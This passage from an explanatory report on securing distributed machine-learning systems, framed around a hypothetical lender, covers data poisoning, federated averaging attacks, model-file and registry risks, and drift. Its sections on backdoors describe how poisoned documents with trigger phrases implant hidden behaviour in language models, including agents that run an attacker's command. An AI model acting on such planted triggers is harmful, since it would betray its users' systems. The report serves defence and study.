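| 0.25 | 33.43% | 89.40% | 83.27% | 98.83% |

The percentages are accuracies when the training and the attack allowed changes of the same size. Accuracy fell by up to about three percentage points when the training allowed smaller changes than the attack. So adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did little harm to normal performance, at least on a simple task.

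The automatic trigger is less convincing. To measure accuracy on incoming data, the system needs the right answers, and Bouras and colleagues do not explain where these would come from. The lender would wait months to learn who had defaulted. A few bad inputs would also barely lower average accuracy. If the old model normally gets about 99 per cent of digits right and the trigger is a fall of five percentage points, even the strongest attack would not set it off if altered digits made up less than about 7 per cent of the traffic. Accuracy can also fall because real-world conditions have changed, in which case adversarial training is the wrong fix.

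The attack on the new model used only the one-step FGSM, although the defence was trained with the stronger PGD. An adaptive attacker would use a method at least as strong as PGD. An insider who can read the model from shared storage has too much access. Restricting that access would deny the attacker the model's gradients and take far fewer resources than retraining.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

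In 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues argued that research on adversarial inputs had drifted away from what real attackers do, since they rarely need the methods it studies. Vassilev and colleagues describe one case from that work, a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones. Their creators had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and had not calculated the best change.

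However, the sample of uncertain cases might miss a carefully optimised page that made the detector confidently wrong. Still, other evidence points the same way. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for unemployment benefits with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the company's checks in a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues also list more technical evasions of malware detectors and an email filter, but these were researchers' demonstrations.

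Criminals probably avoid optimisation because something easier usually works. The break-ins through gateways and serving software fit that explanation, since the intruders mainly wanted keys and computing time. Expense does not explain the choice, because Shafran and colleagues needed about half an hour on one GPU, on average, to find a string for the slowest of their four routers.

The extraction campaigns of 2026 only partly fit the objection. They needed no gradients, and many of the prompts looked ordinary, so Apruzzese and colleagues were right about how attackers work in that respect. But extraction is one of the attacks in NIST's catalogue, and if the companies' accounts are roughly accurate, attackers have carried it out on an enormous scale. The manipulation that OpenAI describes also closely resembles the adversarial inputs that researchers study. The objection is therefore a good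 reason to doubt that criminals are calculating tiny changes to loan applications, but a weak reason to ignore attacks made through a model's own answers. A lender with a small security budget should put forged payslips and stolen provider keys well ahead of FGSM. If it sells its scores through a public interface, it should also keep a single count of each user's requests.

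## Poisoned data, training updates and model files

Poisoning is tampering with training data, training updates or model files before a model is in use. It can make the model worse at everything or plant a **backdoor**, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoor is harder to find because ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger.

The lender's scoring model learns from the lender's own loans. An outsider could poison it by taking out loans and then repaying or defaulting on them, but that is slow and expensive. Over months, the poisoning might be mistaken for drift, and an attacker could aim it at one group of applicants. The assistant is more exposed to poisoning because the language model behind it learned from the web, where anyone can publish.

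### Images that change after a dataset lists them

Many image collections are too large, or legally too awkward, for their maintainers to copy and distribute. The maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. By then, an address may serve a different image from the one the maintainer saw. In **split-view poisoning**, an attacker exploits this difference. For example, the attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and choose the images it serves.

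*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, puts the cost of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some. The figures come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, for which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked up the prices of expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.05 per cent.

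These prices cover only control of the images, and an effective attack must also change how a model trained on them behaves. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

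The researchers also bought some expired domains and tracked requests for the images once hosted there, without serving any. They recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had done so. In one older dataset, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

The maintainer can prevent the attack by publishing a hash of every image, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets in the study now do this. The check also discards images with harmless changes, such as resizing by the owner. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so the check would discard the other 62 per cent.

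Split-view poisoning depends on how the data is distributed, since the images in LAION-400M are hosted on 5.6 million domains that the dataset's maintainers don't control. How the lender arranges its own machines doesn't affect the attack.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but people who train models on Wikipedia use periodic snapshots of it. A malicious edit that is present when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the website minutes later. In **frontrunning**, an attacker times edits to fall just before the snapshot.

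According to the NSA guidance, attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. This figure also comes from Carlini and colleagues, who estimated it from records of past edits without making any themselves. The English Wikipedia took snapshots twice a month and went through its articles in a regular order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. Roughly 32 per cent of corrections came more than an hour after the bad edit. From these figures, they calculated that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would survive into the snapshot.

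The calculation uses cautious assumptions about timing, but it leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive IP addresses. Carlini and colleagues expected these to keep a real attacker below 6.5 per cent, but the official guidance omits this qualification. Wikipedia is also a small part of language models' training data. It makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

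Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by snapshotting articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Subtle edits that look valid to a human editor would still get through.

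### The experiment with 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If that were true, poisoning larger models would require an impractical number of documents, because they train on more text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The models read about 20 tokens per parameter, except for some of the smaller ones, which read half or double that.

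Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

If a model gave every token a probability of 1/200, its perplexity would be 200. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

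Adding clean data therefore did little to weaken the attack. The researchers also fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack required.

The number 250 belongs to this one backdoor, which is about the simplest possible and does little damage. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Two later studies tried more harmful behaviour:

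| Study | Training | What the trigger causes | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | From scratch, up to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 100 failed; 250 worked |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | A hidden tool call | Fewer than 750 always failed; success was common from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | From scratch, 4 billion parameters, then clean further training | An attacker's command on the user's computer | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of prompts; about 500,000 worked on 10.5% |

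*SilentCall* (2026) supports the main finding of Souly and colleagues. In 161 training runs, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed to install it, even when they made up nearly half the data. The clean examples taught the model to misbehave only when the trigger appeared. If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model would misbehave too openly for the backdoor to stay hidden.

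In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked poisoned data through the whole process of building an agent that runs commands. The 1.4 per cent result comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8 per cent, so chance plays a large part at these levels. Even so, ten times the well-known figure of 250 poisoned documents had very little effect on a more complicated behaviour.

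The attack worked much better when Hu and colleagues used an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger instead of a rare string of characters. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the success rate in the largest model was 92.7 per cent. They counted a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8 per cent per attempt would produce that score. That is still alarming for a command that could take over a computer. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5 per cent against 58.3 after the first stage of training), so the lender's evaluation job would not have detected the poisoning.

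Researchers disagree about whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the file path rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Poisoning raised the favoured company's score by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean instruction training, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger. Clean training may weaken a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that is absent from the clean data, but neither study tested this.

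Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. They simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, the software that extracts text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted ones, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. They posted only on their own test sites and used one open set of filters, so the rate for a commercial developer could be quite different.

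### Averaging updates from several lenders

In federated learning, many parties compute training updates on their own data and send only the updates to be combined. Suppose the lender and four competitors want a shared fraud model but cannot show one another their customers' records. In the usual method, **federated averaging**, they repeat three steps:

1. A coordinator sends the current model, *w*, to every party.
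2. Each party *k* trains the model on its own *n*ₖ records and returns the change, *u*ₖ.
3. The coordinator adds the average change, giving more weight to parties with more records:

*w*(new) = *w* + (*n*₁*u*₁ + *n*₂*u*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

Suppose all five lenders have the same number of records, so their updates count equally in the average. For one parameter, four honest lenders send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a dishonest one sends −20. The average is (4.0 − 20) / 5 = −3.2, so the dishonest lender has reversed the direction of training for that parameter. A sufficiently extreme update can move the average to any value.

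**Robust aggregation** replaces the average with a rule that is less affected by extreme values. One such rule is to use the median, or middle value, which is 1.0 for the five updates. Another is Krum. If there are *n* parties and up to *f* may be dishonest, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total. With *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, each total covers two neighbours. The total is 0² + 0.1² = 0.01 for an update of 1.0 and 20.9² + 21² ≈ 878 for −20, so Krum also selects 1.0.

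A patient attacker can send updates that look normal. Suppose five honest lenders send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two dishonest ones both send 0.8. Nothing here is out of range, yet every rule gives a result below the honest average of 1.0:

| Rule | One update of −20 among five | Two updates of 0.8 among seven |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −3.2 | 0.94 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.8 |

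In the second case the plain average does best. Krum does worst because the two dishonest updates are identical to each other and to one honest update, so they have the closest neighbours. Each shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every round and across millions of parameters. The more the honest updates differ, the further the attacker can shift the result, and updates from lenders with different kinds of customers may differ a great deal. A robust rule may also discard an honest lender's update because that lender's customers are unusual.

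Distribution is part of the cause of this kind of poisoning. A company that trains on its own records has no outside updates to accept. If the five lenders pooled their records instead, a dishonest lender could still submit false records, but the others could inspect them. With federated learning, the lenders give up that inspection to protect customers' privacy. The lender's three regions do not create the same problem, because they all belong to the lender and send their logs to one store.

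### Files that run code and names that change hands

Pickle, the format that let outsiders run code on serving engines, is also common for model files, so loading a malicious model can run an attacker's code. Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Some models also come with their own code, which cautious operators refuse to run.

A safe file format protects the computer that loads the model, but the model's weights can still contain a backdoor. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) points out that an attacker can also introduce a backdoor through a system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives to a model, without changing the training data.

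Operators can also download the wrong model even when they use the correct name. Public model registries usually identify a model by its author's name and the model's name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described what can happen when an author's account disappears. If the registry lets someone else register the old author name, that person can upload a different model under the same model name, and any program that still requests the model by name will download the new file. This closely resembles split-view poisoning, but with an abandoned account instead of an expired domain. The lender can avoid it by keeping its own copy of the model or by recording the hash of the exact version it tested.

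Software libraries carry a similar risk. In March 2026, criminals published malicious copies of LiteLLM, which victims installed themselves, so the attackers didn't need to find a flaw in any gateway. A library runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, and for LiteLLM these often include access to the providers' keys.

Cloud-native practices can raise or lower this risk. If the lender's weekly training container downloads the newest libraries each time it starts, it could install a malicious release in any week, whereas a server set up once and left alone might miss it. If the lender instead builds an image from versions it has checked, every container started from that image gets those versions.

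### What a signature proves

To sign a model, its developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the list and that the files haven't changed since. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that operators still have to check signatures by hand when they download models for serving.

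A signature proves where a model came from but not how it behaves. If poisoned data has given the lender's new scoring model a backdoor, the lender will still sign the model, and every check will pass. Kliukovkin also describes a less obvious weakness, in which an attacker who controls the storage replaces the current model with an older one that carries a genuine signature, or with a different model signed by the same team. The lender's replicas might then accept last year's scoring model, or the marketing team's model for predicting who opens emails. The check therefore has to cover the model's name and version as well as the signer.

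The lender could instead put the current model's hash in its deployment settings, so that a replica accepts only that model and rejects older versions, even those with a valid signature. This works only if the attacker cannot change the settings, and the lender must update the hash with every weekly release.

### Where Kubernetes can check a model

Before Kubernetes starts a group of containers, it can compare the request with the cluster's rules, a step known as admission. A rule might require a valid signature on every container image. Models usually escape this check, because a start-up program downloads them after admission. Kliukovkin studied four ways of delivering a model in KServe and timed three of them with a file of 140 GB, about the size of a language model with 70 billion parameters:

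| How the model arrives | Can admission rules verify it? | First start on a machine | Later starts on that machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes mounts it as an image | Yes | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| A second container holds it | Yes | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| A start-up program downloads it from storage | No | 39 minutes | 40.7 minutes |
| A start-up program downloads it as an image | No | Not measured | Not measured |

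The two methods that admission rules can verify are slow at first, because the machine writes the file to disk and then unpacks it. The machine then keeps a copy, so another replica there starts in seconds. When a start-up program downloads the model from storage, every new replica fetches it again. Today's checking tools need special configuration to detect a model mounted as an image, so admission rules can't verify that method by default.

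Repeated downloads give an attacker more opportunities. Suppose someone alters the lender's stored model at noon. Any replica that the orchestrator adds that afternoon loads the altered model, while those running since the morning keep the original. A single server that loaded its model last week would be unaffected until it restarted. In this case, distribution and automatic scaling add to the risk, but only if the replicas load the stored model without checking it.

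Kliukovkin proposed that KServe's start-up program check hashes and signatures, since no other part of the platform handles every downloaded byte. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time. Computing it afterwards added 53 per cent, or about 20 minutes for the largest file, because the machine had to read the whole file again. Kliukovkin did not measure the overhead of checking signatures.

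KServe had not adopted the proposal when Kliukovkin published it. He wrote the code for two of the four delivery methods, though he has released his data so that others can repeat the tests. The tests ran on one machine with nearby storage, and times could differ on a large cluster. They also left out the time needed to load a real language model onto a GPU, so the 11.7 seconds would be longer in practice.

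The proposed check would run once, before the model starts, so a malicious container in the same group might still alter the file afterwards. A strict check would also let anyone who could delete the signatures from storage cause an outage, because new replicas couldn't start and the lender would have too few on a busy day. Kliukovkin accepts that risk, and he is probably right to do so for a model that decides who gets a loan.

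## Model drift from the world, the infrastructure and attackers

Even without poisoning, a model's performance can get worse while its file stays the same. A lending model's results also depend on who applies for loans, on the software that supplies its data and runs it, and on whether anyone is trying to exploit it. Distributing the system across many machines creates many more ways for that software to change, though it has little effect on who applies.

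### Three ways for a loan model to go out of date

Let *X* stand for the features of a loan application and *Y* for the outcome, either default or repayment. *P*(*X*) is the mix of applicants, *P*(*Y*) is the overall default rate, and *P*(*Y*|*X*) is the chance that an applicant with particular features will default. The lender's scoring model estimates *P*(*Y*|*X*).

- **Covariate shift** changes *P*(*X*) but not *P*(*Y*|*X*). If the lender starts advertising at universities, it gets more applicants aged 22. Each is as likely to default as a similar 22-year-old was before, though the model may score them badly if it learned from very few.
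- **Label shift** changes *P*(*Y*), while defaulters as a group, and repayers as a group, look the same as before. In a recession, for example, the lender may simply get more defaulters of the usual sort.
- **Concept drift** changes *P*(*Y*|*X*). When interest rates rise, people with variable-rate mortgages, who used to be safe borrowers, may start to default more often.

Suppose the default rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent through label shift alone. Every applicant's odds of default then rise by the same factor:

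(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.11

The customer the model scored at 0.07 had odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Her new odds are about 0.159, a probability of 0.137. The model still returns 0.07, so the lender, whose cut-off is 0.10, approves a loan it should have refused. Label shift has therefore also changed *P*(*Y*|*X*), so the three categories overlap. But the same factor corrects every score, so the lender can repair this kind of drift without retraining.

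Drift also varies in speed. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes sudden drift, incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages, and gradual drift, in which the old and new patterns alternate until the old one disappears. Some patterns recur, such as borrowing before Christmas. A lender running its model on a single server would also face all these kinds of drift.

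### Detecting drift from errors or from inputs

An error-based detector compares predictions with outcomes. If the model normally misjudges 8 per cent of loans, the error rate in a sample of 1,000 varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. A rate of 11 per cent would be more than three standard deviations above normal, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Many detectors have two levels of alarm, as Korycki and Krawczyk explain. A warning makes the system save recent examples and train a replacement in the background, and a full alarm puts the replacement into service.

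Loan outcomes arrive late. If the lender counts a loan as a default after three missed monthly payments and approves 2,000 loans a week, it will approve about 26,000 more before it can count the first bad one as an error. It also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

A distribution-based detector needs no outcomes, because it compares recent inputs or scores with older ones. It can raise an alarm on the first day, but it also reacts to harmless changes. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, warn that these false alarms waste the effort of the experts who must check them and make people stop trusting the detector. An earlier method of theirs monitors only the cases the model is unsure about. The lender could do something similar by tracking the share of applications that score between 0.08 and 0.12, so that a rush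 of borderline applicants would raise an alarm but a rush of very safe ones would not.

| Kind of drift | Error-based detector | Distribution-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Detects it only if the model does worse on the new applicants | Detects it early |
| Label shift | Detects it once outcomes arrive | Often detects it early, because features typical of defaulters become more common |
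| Concept drift | Detects it once outcomes arrive | Misses it if the inputs stay the same |

### One region hidden in an average

Lenders often measure a change in distribution with the **population stability index**. They divide applications into bands and calculate

PSI = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*)

where *e* is the share of applications expected in the band, usually from the training data, and *a* is the actual share. A band adds nothing if the two are equal and a positive amount if they differ. By convention, an index below 0.1 means that the population is stable.

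Suppose the lender groups loans into three size bands and operates in three regions of equal size. Since training, customers in one region have moved from small loans to large ones, while the other two regions have not changed.

| | Small loans | Medium loans | Large loans | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Each unchanged region | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Third region | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.55 |
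| All regions together | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.063 |

The index for the third region alone is (0.2 − 0.5) ln(0.2/0.5) + 0 + (0.5 − 0.2) ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.55, far above the usual alarm threshold. The index for all three regions together is (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.063, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

The index falls much faster than the affected share of customers. For fairly small changes, it depends on the square of the difference, so if a change affects one of three equal regions, pooling them divides the index by about nine. If it affected one of ten, the pooled index would be only 0.006.

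The lender should therefore calculate the index for each region, but small samples make it noisy. If a region received only 20 applications in a week, a three-band index would exceed 0.1 by chance alone about a third of the time. With 200 applications, this would almost never happen.

Pooling the figures is a choice about reporting, and a lender with one server could make the same mistake. Regional monitoring matters more in a distributed system because a software fault may affect only one region. The NSA guidance on data security lists a data pipeline's switch from miles to kilometres among the causes of drift. If an update made one region's feature store return monthly incomes instead of annual ones, the model would score those customers as if they had become poor, even though neither they nor the model had changed.

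### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the model. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers reach it through Anthropic's own interface or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. To keep quality the same everywhere, Anthropic's engineers have to check each change on every platform and configuration.

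The trouble started on 5 August, when a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4's requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally misrouted more of them, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server ("sticky" routing), so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing.

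On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. The configuration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The last bug was hidden for months by a workaround. Claude is too large for one chip, so tens of chips or more share the work of calculating the next token's probabilities and sorting them. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished, and they added the workaround. The token vanished because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model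 configurations, this method could return completely wrong results. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

| Bug | Began in August | Where it occurred | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5th | Anthropic's own interface and, much less often, both cloud platforms | Fix released on 4 September, complete by 18 September |
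| Corrupted output | 25th | Anthropic's own interface | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Token selection | 25th or 26th | Anthropic's own interface | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. They missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the test results were noisy. Average accuracy can hide such a decline. As a hypothetical example, if each misrouted answer were 20 percentage points less likely to be correct, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower overall accuracy by 0.16 points. On a 1,000-question test, the score of a model that gets 80 per cent right has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from chance alone. Even if 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, accuracy would fall by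 only 3.2 points.

Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the change in load balancing. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

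The company reported these figures itself, and outsiders cannot check them or its statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Still, a company has little reason to invent faults of this kind.

Distribution contributed to these problems. The routing error required at least two groups of servers, and the token-selection bug traced back to operations that had to agree across many chips. The faulty configuration could have occurred on a single server, but the engineers would have had far fewer contradictory complaints to sort out with one platform and one group of users.

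### Rounding that depends on other customers

An answer can also change even when every program works as designed. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can affect the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

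Serving engines divide the sums inside a model differently for different batch sizes. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) explains that the same request can therefore give a different numerical result when other customers' requests change the batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab identified this in 2025 as the main reason served language models' outputs vary even with deliberate randomness turned off. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that batch size alone can cause the variation on a single GPU.

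GRIEF, the fuzzing tool, classifies tiny differences like these as harmless, but they can change everything the model writes after a near-tie between two tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied as a result. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation of its score on a mathematics competition was 7.20 percentage points with batches of 8 requests, 8.61 with 16 and 12.58 with 32. The competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, which makes the variation look worse than it is. Larger batches did not always increase the variation. For a non-reasoning model of similar size, the standard deviation fell from 1.92 points with batches of 8 to 1.67 with 16 and zero with 32.

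Engineers can write **batch-invariant** software, which does its arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) found that this slows serving substantially, and suggests that operators so use it mainly for debugging and checking. Results are identical only if the hardware and software stay the same. *DiFR* (2025) notes that real services often mix GPU types and software versions, so anyone checking their output has to allow for some harmless variation.

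Most of this is noise. It becomes drift if the conditions change permanently, for example if growing traffic makes the usual batch larger and shifts the model's average behaviour. The lender's scoring model is at little risk, since a difference in the seventh decimal place matters only for an applicant whose score is almost exactly 0.10. The assistant is at greater risk because it writes long answers.

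### Models that change behind the same name

When the lender's gateway sends overflow questions to an outside provider, it asks for a model by name, but the provider can change what runs under that name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gives safety updates, cost savings and new infrastructure as possible reasons. To save money, for example, a provider may store the model's weights with fewer bits. Leshin, Shah and colleagues point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) that a service can change in these ways and still look healthy on the usual measures, uptime and speed. They also found that the same model behaved differently at different providers, and that some providers' versions were less stable than others.

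Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to find out how often such changes happen. For more than four months they sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints. (An endpoint is the address where a provider offers a particular model.) They asked each for one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They then compared 24 answers with the next 24:

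*S* = the average, over all tokens seen, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

If one token's mean goes from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −1.2 to −3.2, then *S* = (0.2 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.1. The researchers reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

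Even so, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the files. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

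The count is rough because two of the changes appeared in both the free and paid versions of the same model, and another probably affected only how the provider turned tokens into text. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where providers reveal log probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, revealed them.

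*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* avoids that last restriction. Its method finds prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's most likely output, then checks whether the balance between them shifts, which requires only the text of the answers. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a dishonest provider could still cheat by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, or by mixing answers from several models to blur the comparison. *You've Changed* (2025), however, reports that a statistical test on enough generated text can detect when the proportions of models in a mixture change.

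Sometimes an insider causes the change. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

The lender is exposed to such changes mainly because it rents a model. If it hosted its own copy, it would control the weights, although upgrading the serving engine could still alter the answers. For a rented model, sending a fixed prompt every hour is a cheap precaution. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their method costs 14 cents a year per endpoint, at the prices of one OpenAI model.

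### Fraudsters who study the model

Drift can also come from people who change their behaviour because of the model. Suppose fraudsters send the lender trial applications and discover that its model rarely rejects anyone who claims five years at the same address. Soon they make that claim in every application. Sethi and Kantardzic call this **adversarial drift**, and it differs from ordinary drift in three ways. Only the malicious cases change. The change depends on the model in use, because a different model would have different weaknesses. Finally, the change is useful to the fraudsters only if it makes the model fail.

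Retraining helps until the fraudsters study the new model. If they learn to imitate honest applicants perfectly, retraining may stop working, because no model can then separate the two groups using the existing features. The lender then has to find new features. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore think it can be worth making a model slightly easier to evade if that keeps attacks detectable and the model repairable. They report that a system designed on this principle detected adversarial drift while using labels for fewer than 6 per cent of cases on average.

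This is evasion repeated over time, and it leaves the training data alone. Korycki and Krawczyk consider an attacker who feeds false examples to a system that keeps learning, so that it adapts to something that is not happening. They describe two forms:

- *Instance-based poisoning* adds separate false examples, such as cases with the wrong label. It rarely sets off a false drift alarm, but it can make the system adapt too little or too much when real drift occurs.
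- *Concept-based poisoning* adds a group of false examples that fit together and look like a genuine new pattern. It can trigger a false alarm, or cancel out the adaptation to a real change. It also requires far more knowledge of the data.

Both can use up a limited budget for experts, who must spend time on the false cases even if they recognise them as false. In a related attack, an attacker could send bad inputs to the Kubeflow system that retrains a digit-recognition model whenever its accuracy falls, just to make it retrain again and again.

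In tests on 12 data streams, Korycki and Krawczyk gave between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples wrong labels. Five existing drift detectors worked at the lower levels, but as the share rose, the models they controlled often did little better than chance. The researchers' own detector, which reduces the influence of extreme examples, performed much better at those levels. However, the wrong labels were random rather than designed to defeat it. Few attackers could control even 5 per cent of a lender's loan records.

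### Poisoning slow enough to pass as drift

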